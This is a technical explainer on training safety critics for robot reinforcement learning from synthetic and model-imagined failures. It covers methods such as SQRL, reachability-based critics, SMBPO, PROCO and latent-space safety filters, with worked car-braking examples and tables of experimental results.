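# Synthetic and adversarially generated failures for training safety critics

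## What is a safety critic, and why does it need examples of failure?

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates whether failure will follow from a given state, or from taking a given action in that state. Roboticists train safety critics so that a machine learning by trial and error can avoid its worst errors. For example, a legged robot can avoid a step that would topple it, and a car can brake while braking still helps. The critic has to learn from examples, and the most informative ones are failures such as falls, collisions and dropped objects. Collecting these with real machines is expensive and sometimes forbidden.

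Researchers therefore manufacture failures. They run learned models of the world forward until something goes wrong, search simulators for conditions that cause a crash, train a second learner to disturb the first, or alter recordings of safe behaviour so that they show a violation. The word "generator" covers all of these methods. A manufactured failure is useful only if a critic trained on it also recognises the real hazard.

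Safety critics come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each state. A value function predicts how well things will go from a state under some policy. If it also takes an action as input, researchers write it Q(s,a). Most value functions predict future reward, but a safety critic predicts whether the agent will enter the failure set, which contains the states that count as failures in themselves, such as a collision.

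The critic is usually part of a safety filter. The policy proposes an action, the critic scores it, and the filter replaces it with a safer one if the critic predicts failure. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), describes two ways to find the replacement: draw new actions from the policy until one passes, or adjust the proposed action by optimisation until its score is acceptable. If the policy doesn't account for safety and keeps moving toward danger, the filter intervenes repeatedly near the edge of the safe region. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, by Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), describes the resulting motion as erratic and jittery.

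### The critic as a probability of failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), on an indicator I(s) that equals 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. Their critic estimates the discounted probability that the agent will fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value at one moment to the value one step later:

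Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A failure state has the value 1. Any other state has γ times the average value of the next state and action, so later failures count for less. Training repeatedly moves the network's output for each recorded state and action toward the right-hand side of the equation.

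SQRL's filter gives zero probability to actions that score above a threshold, and if no sampled action passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. With the default threshold of 0.1 and discount of 0.7, a certain failure six steps ahead scores about 0.12 and triggers the filter, but one seven steps ahead scores about 0.08 and does not. The discount therefore limits how early a warning can come, no matter how good the data is.

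### Doomed states

The hard part of the critic's job is to recognise a coming failure before it happens. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s toward a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 100/10 = 10 m. At 9 m from the wall, the car is still undamaged, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 3 m/s. It is in a doomed state, one that is not yet a failure but where no available action can prevent failure. Papers also call such states infeasible or irrecoverable. The hazard boundary separates doomed and failed states from those where the agent can still avoid failure. For this car at this speed, the boundary lies 10 m from the wall.

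The Bellman update carries the failure label backwards, so nobody has to label the doomed states by hand. Suppose a simulator records the braking car every half second. The first three records put it 9 m, 4.6 m and 1.5 m from the wall, and by the fourth it has hit the wall. Only the fourth record has I(s) = 1. If the critic starts at zero everywhere, the first round of updates raises the crash record's value to 1 and changes nothing else. The second round raises the value at 1.5 m to 0.7, because the next record now has the value 1. The third raises the value at 4.6 m to 0.49, and the fourth raises the value at 9 m to 0.34.

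This knowledge comes too late to help at 9 m, but it is useful at 11 m. From there, full braking stops the car with a metre to spare, so braking scores 0. Holding the speed for half a second takes the car to 6 m, which is doomed, so holding the speed at 11 m scores 0.34. The filter can now reject holding the speed and allow braking.

A critic can misplace the hazard boundary in either direction. In a false-safe error, it rates a state as safe when the agent has already failed or can no longer avoid failure. If the critic rates the car as safe at 9 m, the filter doesn't intervene and the car crashes. In a false-unsafe error, it rates a state as unsafe when the agent can still avoid failure. If it rates the car as unsafe at 12 m, the car brakes two metres early and loses a little time. Because the damage from a crash may be irreparable, designers usually accept many needless interventions to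 prevent one crash.

The two kinds of error also differ in how they are discovered. A false-safe error during training leads to a failure, which enters the data and corrects the critic. A false-unsafe error makes the filter block a harmless action, so the critic may never get the data that would correct it, and its caution can reinforce itself. This caution shows in SQRL's results. On a task in which a simulated robot hand rotates a cube, the hand dropped the cube less often under SQRL than under any rival method, but an unconstrained learner did the task better.

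The threshold sets the trade-off between the errors. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 but crossed the bridge at 0.2.

### The critic as a worst margin

Another formulation comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can reach or avoid a given set. It replaces the yes-or-no indicator with a margin function l(s), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the car, l can be the distance to the wall, continued below zero as if the car could pass through it. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will reach if it acts as well as possible from s onward, and the hazard boundary is where V crosses zero. At 9 m the margin is +9, but the value is −1, because the car can't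 stop until it is one metre past the wall's surface. At 12 m the value is +2.

*CrossSafe* (2026) gives the plain form of the equation for robot safety filters: V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the agent can secure next. This equation is correct but hard to learn from, because it has false solutions. If V is −100 everywhere, lower than any margin, both sides equal −100, so the equation holds even though V marks every state as unsafe. Reinforcement learning relies on updates that are contractions, meaning that each update brings any two candidate functions closer together, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. The plain equation lacks this property. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) addresses the same defect in critics that treat safety as a binary property.

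Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, restored the contraction with a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends at once and only the present margin counts. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst margin, a result restated in *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots. Learning V scales to larger systems than classical methods, which compute V on a grid. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of these classical methods at about five continuous state variables. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, then moved to simulated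 systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

Discounting has a drawback, which the car example illustrates. The table gives the exact solution of each equation at every half second while the car is under full braking.

| Time | Margin l (m) | Speed (m/s) | Failure probability, γ = 0.7 | V, γ = 0.9 | V, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9.0 | 10.0 | 0.34 | +0.75 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 s | 4.6 | 7.5 | 0.49 | −0.16 | −0.91 |
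| 1.0 s | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.70 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| 1.5 s | −0.4 | 2.5 | 1.00 | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| 2.0 s | −1.0 | 0 | episode over | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With γ = 0.9, the value at 9 m is positive because the large current margin outweighs the future crash, so even a critic that has learned its equation perfectly makes a false-safe error. With γ = 0.99, the error disappears. Hsu and colleagues note more generally that the discounted equation for safety alone, unlike their version with a goal added, is not guaranteed to err on the side of caution. Some false-safe errors therefore come from the equation, and more failure data will not remove them.

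### Whose failure does the critic predict?

SQRL's critic estimates whether a particular policy will fail, while V in the reachability equation estimates whether the best possible policy could avoid failure, because the equation takes the maximum over actions. For example, a driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. With only 15 m left, that driver will crash, and a critic for that driver's policy should predict the crash. But the state is not doomed, because full braking would prevent the crash.

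The reachability equation can also be applied to a single policy by replacing the maximum with the action the policy takes. Rao and colleagues do this and distinguish the policy's safe set from the largest safe set, which control theorists call the viability kernel. The viability kernel always contains the policy's safe set.

The choice affects how to interpret a critic's training data. Srinivasan and colleagues worried that a critic trained on everything the agent had done would be too pessimistic, since the poor policies of early training fail even after a careful action. They wanted their critic to estimate the risk of failure under the filtered policy, from which the critic removes risky actions. Their implementation gathers data with the filtered policy but draws the next action a′ in the Bellman update from the unfiltered one, because the critic rejected most safe actions at the start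 of training. In practice, the critic's estimates therefore lie somewhere between those for the two policies.

### Why failure-free data does not suffice

Suppose the records contain only cars that braked in time. Then I(s) is 0 in every record, and a network that outputs zero for every input satisfies SQRL's equation exactly, with zero training loss. That network rates the car at 9 m as safe. The reachability critic has the same problem despite its margin function. If every recorded margin is positive and the critic's values are computed only from recorded transitions, each value is an average of positive numbers and is therefore positive. The state "9 m away at 10 m/s" never appears in such records, so the loss does not penalise a wrong answer there. A network may happen to output a warning for an unfamiliar state, but nothing in the data trained it to. Methods that learn offline, from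 a fixed set of recordings, cannot collect the missing cases.

The proof behind SQRL depends on the same point, because it assumes that the training data cover all the states and actions the agent will meet later. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pre-trained the critic where failures are tolerable, which could be in simulation or on a slow-moving robot, and then moved it to a harder task. All their experiments ran in simulation. While learning the new task, the agent fell into the lava in about 1% of cases, and a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third of the rate without a critic. These rates exclude the falls during pre-training, which supplied the critic's examples.

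Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried to do without a separate phase by training the critic on the agent's own experience from the beginning. They deliberately made the critic pessimistic by adding a term to the usual Bellman error that raises the predicted failure probability of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. As a result, the critic rates unfamiliar actions as riskier than they probably are. Before each step, the agent draws actions until one scores below a risk threshold. If none does after 100 attempts, it takes the least risky one. This limit keeps the agent from stopping when the critic overestimates risk so much that no action passes.

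The method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods across five simulated tasks, which included a car avoiding traps, a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot learning to walk. Even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure probability to 0, quite a few failures occurred, most of them early, while the critic was still inaccurate, and the rate took about 500 episodes to settle. They explain that an agent whose only safety information is a signal that it has failed must fail a few times to learn anything about safety. Making the critic pessimistic about unfamiliar actions postpones the problem, because general pessimism doesn't separate harmless unfamiliar actions from catastrophic ones. Zhao and colleagues add that the method's theoretical guarantee weakens if the critic is imperfect, as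 it always is at the start of training. A good reachability estimate also takes many samples, as the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, and these are hard to collect in a small number of attempts.

A smaller experiment in the same work is more directly relevant to manufactured failures. Before training began, Bharadhwaj and colleagues put 1,000 records into the car's memory, each marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap. Failures during training fell well below their earlier level, so labelled examples from outside the agent's own experience replaced some of the crashes it would otherwise have learned from. The experiment covered one simulated task, and its labels were correct by construction, which is not guaranteed when a generator produces the examples.

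### What a manufactured failure must contain

A manufactured failure needs a state, dynamics that lead to it, and a label. For the car, the state is contact with the wall, the dynamics are the rule by which speed and braking turn one position into the next, and the label records that contact counts as a failure. Without the dynamics, the critic learns only that touching walls is bad, so it can't warn before contact. The transitions from 9 m to the wall let the update pass the warning back to a position where there is still time to act.

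Each of these can be wrong while the others are right. A generator may produce a state that the real machine never enters, or join real states by a physically impossible transition. Label errors are the least obvious. When the timid driver crashes from 15 m, the unsafe label is correct at the moment of contact. But if a generator marks the whole recording as unsafe, it also mislabels the state at 15 m, where braking harder would have prevented the crash. The data then contains a false-unsafe error before training starts.

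## How can a learned dynamics model supply failures that never happened?

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Researchers can fit one to recordings of safe operation and then run it forward with actions that nobody took. Suppose every recorded driver braked in time. The recordings still show how speed and braking change a car's position, so a model trained on them can predict what would happen if a car 11 m from a wall kept travelling at 10 m/s. The car would be 6 m away after half a second and 1 m away after one second, and it would hit the wall within 1.5 seconds. This gives the critic a sequence of states that ends in a crash, without any real car crashing.

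For this approach, someone must specify which states count as failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) argues that engineers often know this in advance. For example, a car should not be on the wrong side of the road, and a patient's blood glucose should not spike. A learner with a dynamics model can check the states the model predicts against the engineer's specification instead of waiting for a real failure.

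### From recorded transitions to imagined crashes

The procedure starts with an ensemble, a group of dynamics models trained on the same recorded transitions. Each model is a neural network that outputs a mean and a spread for the next state. The networks start from different random weights and process the data in different orders, so their predictions differ. The differences are usually small where data is plentiful and larger where it is sparse, so they give a rough measure of how far to trust the predictions.

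The algorithm then draws a state from the recordings and runs the models forward from it for a few steps. This is called a branched rollout because the simulated trajectory branches off a real one. Rollouts are kept short because each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors accumulate and can lead to states unlike any in the models' training data. The policy chooses the actions, and the algorithm adds random noise to them so that some rollouts contain mistakes the policy would rarely make without the noise.

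A rule labels each predicted state as a failure or not. The critic then trains on both recorded and imagined transitions, and the Bellman update carries the failure labels back to earlier states.

### SMBPO and the price of a crash

Thomas and colleagues built an early version of this procedure, SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimisation). It uses a single value function for both reward and safety, with no separate safety critic, because the algorithm treats failure as a permanent state with a reward of −C at every step. This value function can replace a safety critic only if C is large enough that, in any state, actions leading to failure score below safe ones.

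The necessary size of the penalty depends on how long a doomed agent can keep collecting reward. Thomas and colleagues assume that every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps, H\*, whatever the agent does. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s² takes two seconds to stop, so if it is too close to a wall to stop in time, it hits the wall within four half-second steps. The assumption rules out systems where failure can be certain yet arbitrarily far off.

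Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H\* steps and then −C forever, which is worth

[r_max · (1 − γ^H\*) − C · γ^H\*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever and collect at least r_min at every step, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ). The unsafe action therefore always scores lower if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H\* − r_max

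With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H\* = 10, γ^H\* is about 0.904, so C must exceed 0.106. A doomed agent can collect at most 9.56 in discounted reward before it fails, and a penalty of 0.106 at every step after failure cancels that. If failure can take 100 steps, C must exceed 1.73, and if it can take 500 steps, C must exceed 151. Slower hazards need larger penalties because the agent has longer to collect reward before it fails and the penalty is discounted more.

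This derivation assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. For learned dynamics, Thomas and colleagues analyse a model that outputs a set of possible next states, and their Bellman update uses the worst state in the set. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. With a calibrated model, the values are never overestimated, and the highest-scoring action is safe if its worst-case value is at least r_min / (1 − γ). Far from the recorded data, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

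Unlike the proof, the practical algorithm averages over the ensemble. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better than taking the worst case, probably because the worst case was so conservative that it hindered exploration.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The cheetah failed if its head touched the ground, and the others failed if they fell over. Rollouts lasted ten steps, which worked slightly better than five, and imagined transitions made up 90% of each training batch. SMBPO earned similar or better rewards than four methods without a dynamics model, including SQRL, with far fewer violations. The paper shows the violation counts only as curves, without totals.

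With C set to zero, the underlying algorithm still trained on imagined data but did not penalise failure. It learned about as quickly as with the penalty but had more violations, so the safety gain came from penalising failures and not simply from having more data. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed task learning.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) describes a method that uses no dynamics model and performed about as well on the same four robots, so imagined failures are not the only way to reach this level of safety. The method was slightly worse on the ant and the cheetah, where it needed more examples of unsafe states early in training, and better on the hopper and the humanoid. SMBPO also had real failures to learn from, because it collects its first data with a random policy and keeps refitting its dynamics models to everything the robot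 does, including its falls.

### PROCO: learning from recordings without failures

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes a conflict in this approach. Learning an accurate world model requires visiting potentially unsafe states, but avoiding every violation requires knowing the hazards beforehand. The conflict is most severe offline, where the learner has only fixed recordings that contain no failures.

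Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) designed PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data*, for this case. They give the example of a robot whose operator steps in whenever it is about to hit something. Every recorded state is safe, but in the last ones before each intervention, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the operator had not stepped in. A critic trained on these recordings learns to rate those states as safe.

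PROCO uses a large language model to write its labelling rule, or cost function. The prompt contains the meaning of each number in the robot's state, the safety rule in words, and a request for a short program that returns 0 for a safe state and 1 for an unsafe one. It also includes an instruction to be a little conservative and count some near misses as unsafe.

PROCO then checks the program against data. The program must flag all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the recorded safe states. If the program misses either target, PROCO sends back the percentages and requests a revision, up to ten times, and then keeps the best candidate. The unsafe samples serve only to check the labels, and Xue and colleagues treat them as optional. Without them, PROCO can still check the program against the safe recordings.

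In one task, a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first program flagged hazards within 0.3 m and pillars within 0.45 m, which flagged 2% of the safe states. The second extended the distances to 0.6 m and 0.75 m and flagged 40%. The final version used 0.45 m and 0.6 m. In another task, a walking robot must not exceed a speed of about 2.34. Its recorded state gives only the speed at the end of each time step, so the robot can break the limit during a step without it being recorded. A program that flagged speeds within 5% of the limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. Widening the margin to 10% caught 99, and the final version used 15%.

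### Why PROCO labels some safe states as failures

PROCO can use very short rollouts because it deliberately labels some safe states as failures. Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 10 m/s, first 11 m and then 6 m from a wall, before an operator intervenes. One imagined half-second step from 6 m takes the car to 1 m from the wall if it holds its speed, or to 1.6 m if it brakes fully. Neither action hits the wall within that step, so a one-step rollout contains no collision. If the labelling rule counts everything within 2 m of the wall as a failure, both actions lead to failure, and the critic learns that the car can't avoid it from 6 m at that speed. From the recorded transition between 11 m and 6 m, the critic then learns that holding speed at 11 m also leads to failure.

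The drawback of this choice is that it shifts the hazard boundary. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m to stop, so with the 2 m buffer it must start braking 12 m from the wall. A car that stops safely 1 m from the wall therefore counts as a failure.

PROCO trains seven dynamics models and keeps the five that predict best on a held-out fifth of the data. In the main experiments, each rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts a single step, with random noise added to the action. Each round, PROCO draws ten batches of 50,000 starting states. If any of the five models predicts a state that the cost function flags, the prediction counts as a failure. PROCO keeps only the rollouts that contain a violation, so the critic may learn to associate imagined data itself with danger. PROCO also relabels the original recordings with the cautious cost function.

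### The worst case over the ensemble

PROCO's critic uses a discounted reachability equation like that of Fisac and colleagues, but for imagined transitions it takes the worst prediction in the ensemble:

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min{l(s), min over s′ of max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)}

where s′ ranges over the models' predictions. (Xue and colleagues write it with the opposite sign.) The margin here takes only two values, one for safe states and one for failures, because the cost function gives only a yes or no.

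Suppose a car is 10.2 m from the wall and travelling at 10 m/s. After half a second of full braking, it will be 5.8 m away and travelling at 7.5 m/s. It then needs 5.6 m to stop, so braking is safe. But if one of the five models predicts a remaining distance of 5.5 m, the worst-case update rates braking as unsafe. One pessimistic model is enough to produce a false-unsafe error, while a false-safe error requires all five to be too optimistic.

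The maximum over a′ is a problem offline because the critic's scores are unreliable for actions that never occur in the data. PROCO approximates the maximum with expectile regression, which fits V(s) near the top of the range of scores for actions in the data.

Xue and colleagues prove that the worst-case critic gives every doomed state a negative value if doomed states fail within a fixed number of steps H\* (as in SMBPO), the true dynamics always lie within the ensemble, and γ is close enough to 1. With margins of +1 and −1, the value of a doomed state is at most 1 − 2γ^H\*. For H\* = 10, this bound is −0.81 at γ = 0.99 but +0.30 at γ = 0.9, so the proof needs γ above about 0.93. The result covers only doomed states, so a critic that rated every state as unsafe would also satisfy it.

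The condition on the ensemble is the hardest to meet. Five predicted points will almost never include the exact next state of a continuous system, and Xue and colleagues accept that the condition rarely holds in practice. They therefore prove a second result for models whose error per step is at most δ. In this case, the critic's value for a doomed state can be too high by an amount that grows with δ and with the number of steps to failure. With margins of +1 and −1 and γ = 0.99, their bound guarantees a negative value for errors up to about 0.49 if failure is one step away, but only up to about 0.045 if it is ten steps away. This is why they enlarge the failure set, which puts labelled failures closer to the doomed states.

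Another theorem guarantees, whatever the model error, that adding PROCO to an existing method never changes a recorded state's rating from unsafe to safe. This is because PROCO discards rollouts without violations, and adding only failures can only make the critic more pessimistic. The guarantee would also hold for a generator that labelled arbitrary transitions as failures, so it is not evidence that the boundary between safe and unsafe is in the right place.

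### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline methods and tested them on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety tasks. Twelve tasks involved steering a simple robot or car around hazards to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and five involved robots running under a speed limit. For training, Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from recordings that contained violations. They kept states at varying degrees of risk, so the recordings still included approaches to failure. Recordings from an operator who always stayed well clear of hazards would have fewer useful starting points for one-step rollouts.

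Each episode's cost was divided by 10, and a result of 1 or less counted as safe. A policy could therefore violate the constraint in up to ten time steps per episode and still pass. Rewards are scaled so that the lowest return in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. The table gives averages over all 17 tasks.

| Method | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO |
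|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1 | 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2 | 8 |

FISOR is the clearest example of what goes wrong when a safety critic has no failures to learn from. It maximises reward in states its critic rates as safe and minimises violations elsewhere. Without failures in the data, the critic could not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, so the policy maximised reward almost everywhere. Its average cost was 10.70, compared with 4.44 for a policy that only imitated the recordings.

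Adding PROCO brought FISOR within the limit on every task except two in which the robot must press buttons, but it greatly reduced the reward. On six of the 17 tasks, the reward was 0.03 or lower, about that of the worst recorded episode, so some of these policies were safe mainly because they did very little. The speed-limited ant and cheetah did better, with no violations and about half their former reward.

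A modest amount of real failure data did not make FISOR as safe as PROCO. When Xue and colleagues gave FISOR a tenth of the original unsafe data, its average cost stayed between 6.75 and 7.05 across three random selections, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for PROCO. FISOR's reward was about three times PROCO's. They described the choice between the two as a trade-off between reward and safety only with all the unsafe data.

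PROCO's rollouts helped less when Xue and colleagues added them to three methods that limit expected total violations instead of sorting states by whether failure is avoidable. Average costs fell, in one case from 17.58 to 4.33, but the best of the three was safe on only four tasks.

### Which parts of PROCO matter

Xue and colleagues removed or changed one part of PROCO at a time, using the version built on FISOR.

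| Version | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No dynamics model, only relabelled recordings | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| Imagined failures, but recordings not relabelled | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| No instruction to be conservative | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| Cost function not checked against data | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| No added noise in the actions | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Imagined data also used for reward and policy | 0.58 | 0.05 |

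The version without a dynamics model only relabels the safe recordings with the cautious cost function, and this lowers FISOR's average cost from 10.70 to 1.27. Imagined failures without relabelling lower it to 1.01, so either method alone gives most of the improvement in average cost. The versions differ more in the number of tasks within the limit, which is seven with relabelling alone, nine with imagined failures alone and 15 with both.

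The last row of the table supports training only the critic on imagined rollouts, as PROCO does. When Xue and colleagues also used the rollouts to train the policy and the reward estimates, the cost hardly changed but the reward fell by almost two thirds. They attribute the drop to accumulated model errors, which disturb the reward estimates.

The quality of the cost function also mattered. The average cost was 1.35 when the language model received only one round of feedback and 0.90 when it received five. The cost was 0.60 with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was used in the main experiments, 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

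### How far ahead to imagine

The proofs for SMBPO and PROCO suggest using rollouts long enough to reach every failure, but in PROCO's tests longer rollouts raised the average cost, from 0.60 with one step to 0.87 with two and 4.41 with five. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 to 6.18. On the five speed-limit tasks it rose only from 0.15 to 0.18.

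Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the dynamics models, which are less accurate on the navigation tasks because those are harder to learn. In those tasks, the robot senses hazards through radar readings, while the state of a running robot consists of joint angles and speeds. This fits the SMBPO results, where ten-step rollouts worked slightly better than five-step ones on similar running robots. The best rollout length therefore depends on the system, and finding it by trial, as Xue and colleagues did, means running policies that may fail.

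### Checking the learned boundary

A policy that hardly moves has low costs even if its critic is wrong about most states, so low costs don't show whether the critic has found the hazard boundary. Xue and colleagues therefore compared PROCO's critic with a version of FISOR trained on a large amount of real unsafe data, which they call the FISOR Oracle. The two critics mostly agreed on which states were safe, and PROCO almost never rated a state as safe that the Oracle rated as unsafe.

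This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because the Oracle is itself a learned critic and can misplace the boundary. If both critics make the same mistake, the comparison counts it as agreement. We would also expect few false-safe disagreements from a critic whose labels deliberately exaggerate the failure set. Researchers could run a more direct test by resetting a simulator to a disputed state and searching for actions that avoid failure.

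PROCO also depends on a cost function that can detect the hazard from the robot's state. If the hazard can't be inferred from the recorded measurements, no program can label the rollouts correctly. Camera images pose a related problem. Xue and colleagues judge that vision-language models can't yet write accurate cost functions for images, and that using one to assess every imagined frame would take too many resources. They therefore restrict PROCO to tasks where the state is a list of measurements.

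## Can world models built from images imagine failure?

PROCO needs a program that can recognise a failure from a list of measurements, and for many tasks nobody could write one. If a robot spills a bag of sweets, for example, its joint angles don't show where the sweets are, and engineers have no good simulation of how sweets slide about in a soft bag. A camera does show the spill, so some researchers learn the dynamics from camera images, using a world model that predicts the next image, or a compressed version of it, after each action.

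### From images to a margin function

The world models used for safety critics have an encoder and a transition model. The encoder compresses a camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers z that keeps the information needed to predict the next image. The transition model takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state. A rollout therefore needs only one real image, which the encoder converts into the starting state.

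One of the models described below compresses a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which contains 49,152 numbers, into a latent state of 544. A single image doesn't show motion, so the encoder also receives the model's prediction of the current latent state, which carries information from earlier images. Training requires only recordings of images and actions. In one common design, the model learns to reconstruct each image from its latent state. In another, a pretrained vision network encodes each image, and the transition model learns to predict that network's output for the next image.

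None of this separates failures from successes, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) adds a small classifier network, l(z), trained on images labelled as safe or failed. Its loss is max(0, δ − l(z)) for a safe image and max(0, δ + l(z)) for a failed one. If δ is 1, the loss for a safe image is 0 when it scores 1.2, 0.7 when it scores 0.3, and 1.5 when it scores −0.5. Without δ, a classifier that gave every image a score of zero would have no loss.

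The trained classifier's score is negative for failures and positive otherwise, so it can serve as the margin function. Unlike a distance to a wall, the size of the score doesn't reliably indicate how far away a failure is, because the loss stops falling once a score passes δ.

### Learning the critic inside the model

The critic in Nakamura and colleagues' Latent Safety Filter uses the discounted reachability equation of Fisac and colleagues, with latent states in place of real ones and the classifier as the margin function. If the transition model produces more than one possible next state, the equation averages their values. PROCO takes the worst prediction instead. Nakamura and colleagues mention this as a way to make their critic more cautious but didn't use it.

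The world model is then frozen, and reinforcement learning takes place entirely inside it. Each rollout starts from a recorded image, because a latent state chosen at random might not correspond to any real scene. In the navigation experiment, rollouts stopped after 25 steps to limit drift. Training produces both the critic and a safety policy that picks the actions with the highest value, so nobody has to demonstrate how to recover from danger.

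While the robot runs, the filter encodes the current image, predicts the result of the proposed action one step ahead and computes V for that prediction. The safety policy takes over unless V is above a threshold. In theory the threshold should be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on a real robot to allow for errors.

### Navigation, where the right answer is known

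The first experiment used a task simple enough to solve exactly on a grid. A simulated car moved at 1 m/s, could go straight or turn either way, and had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The world model was trained on 2,000 recordings of random driving, with each image labelled automatically from the car's true position. Random driving in such a small space produces many collisions, so the training data contained ample examples of failure.

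The critic made false-safe errors on 0.3% of states and false-unsafe errors on 2.1%. For a second critic, trained with the car's true position and dynamics, the rates were 1.1% and 0.8%. Working from images therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, and the extra errors were false-unsafe, the more cautious kind. The safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where avoidance was possible, compared with 246 for the policy with true positions.

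These figures are weaker evidence about doomed states than they seem. The car's turning radius of 0.8 m implies that about 70% of the doomed or failed states lie inside the obstacle, where the current image is enough to identify the failure.

Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on recordings without any right turns. The resulting critic wrongly rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the collision, because the training data lacked that way of escape. If the data lacked failures instead, we would expect the critic to rate some unsafe states as safe.

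### Toppling blocks

In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been wrong. The world model and classifier trained on a task policy's practice attempts, which made up 90% of each batch, and on 200 demonstrations by a human operator, some of them unsafe.

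In one recorded sequence, the critic's value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip and the robot could no longer stop them from falling. The classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over.

Nakamura and colleagues compared their critic with one trained with SQRL's equation, using the same world model and classifier for both. Each row of the table covers 50 attempts.

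| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The Latent Safety Filter toppled blocks in 10 attempts, or one in five, and SQRL's stricter version did so in 11, so the two were about equally safe. The Latent Safety Filter's advantage was that it still let the robot do its job.

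### A bag of Skittles

The hardware experiment used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, and counted any spilled sweet as a failure. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories with two cameras. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 an operator grasped the bag without spilling, and in 150 an operator picked it up and spilled sweets on the table. The team then labelled the visible failures by hand.

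In the first test, the filter had to correct a human operator. When the operator gripped the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement. It slowed side-to-side movements and didn't interfere when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

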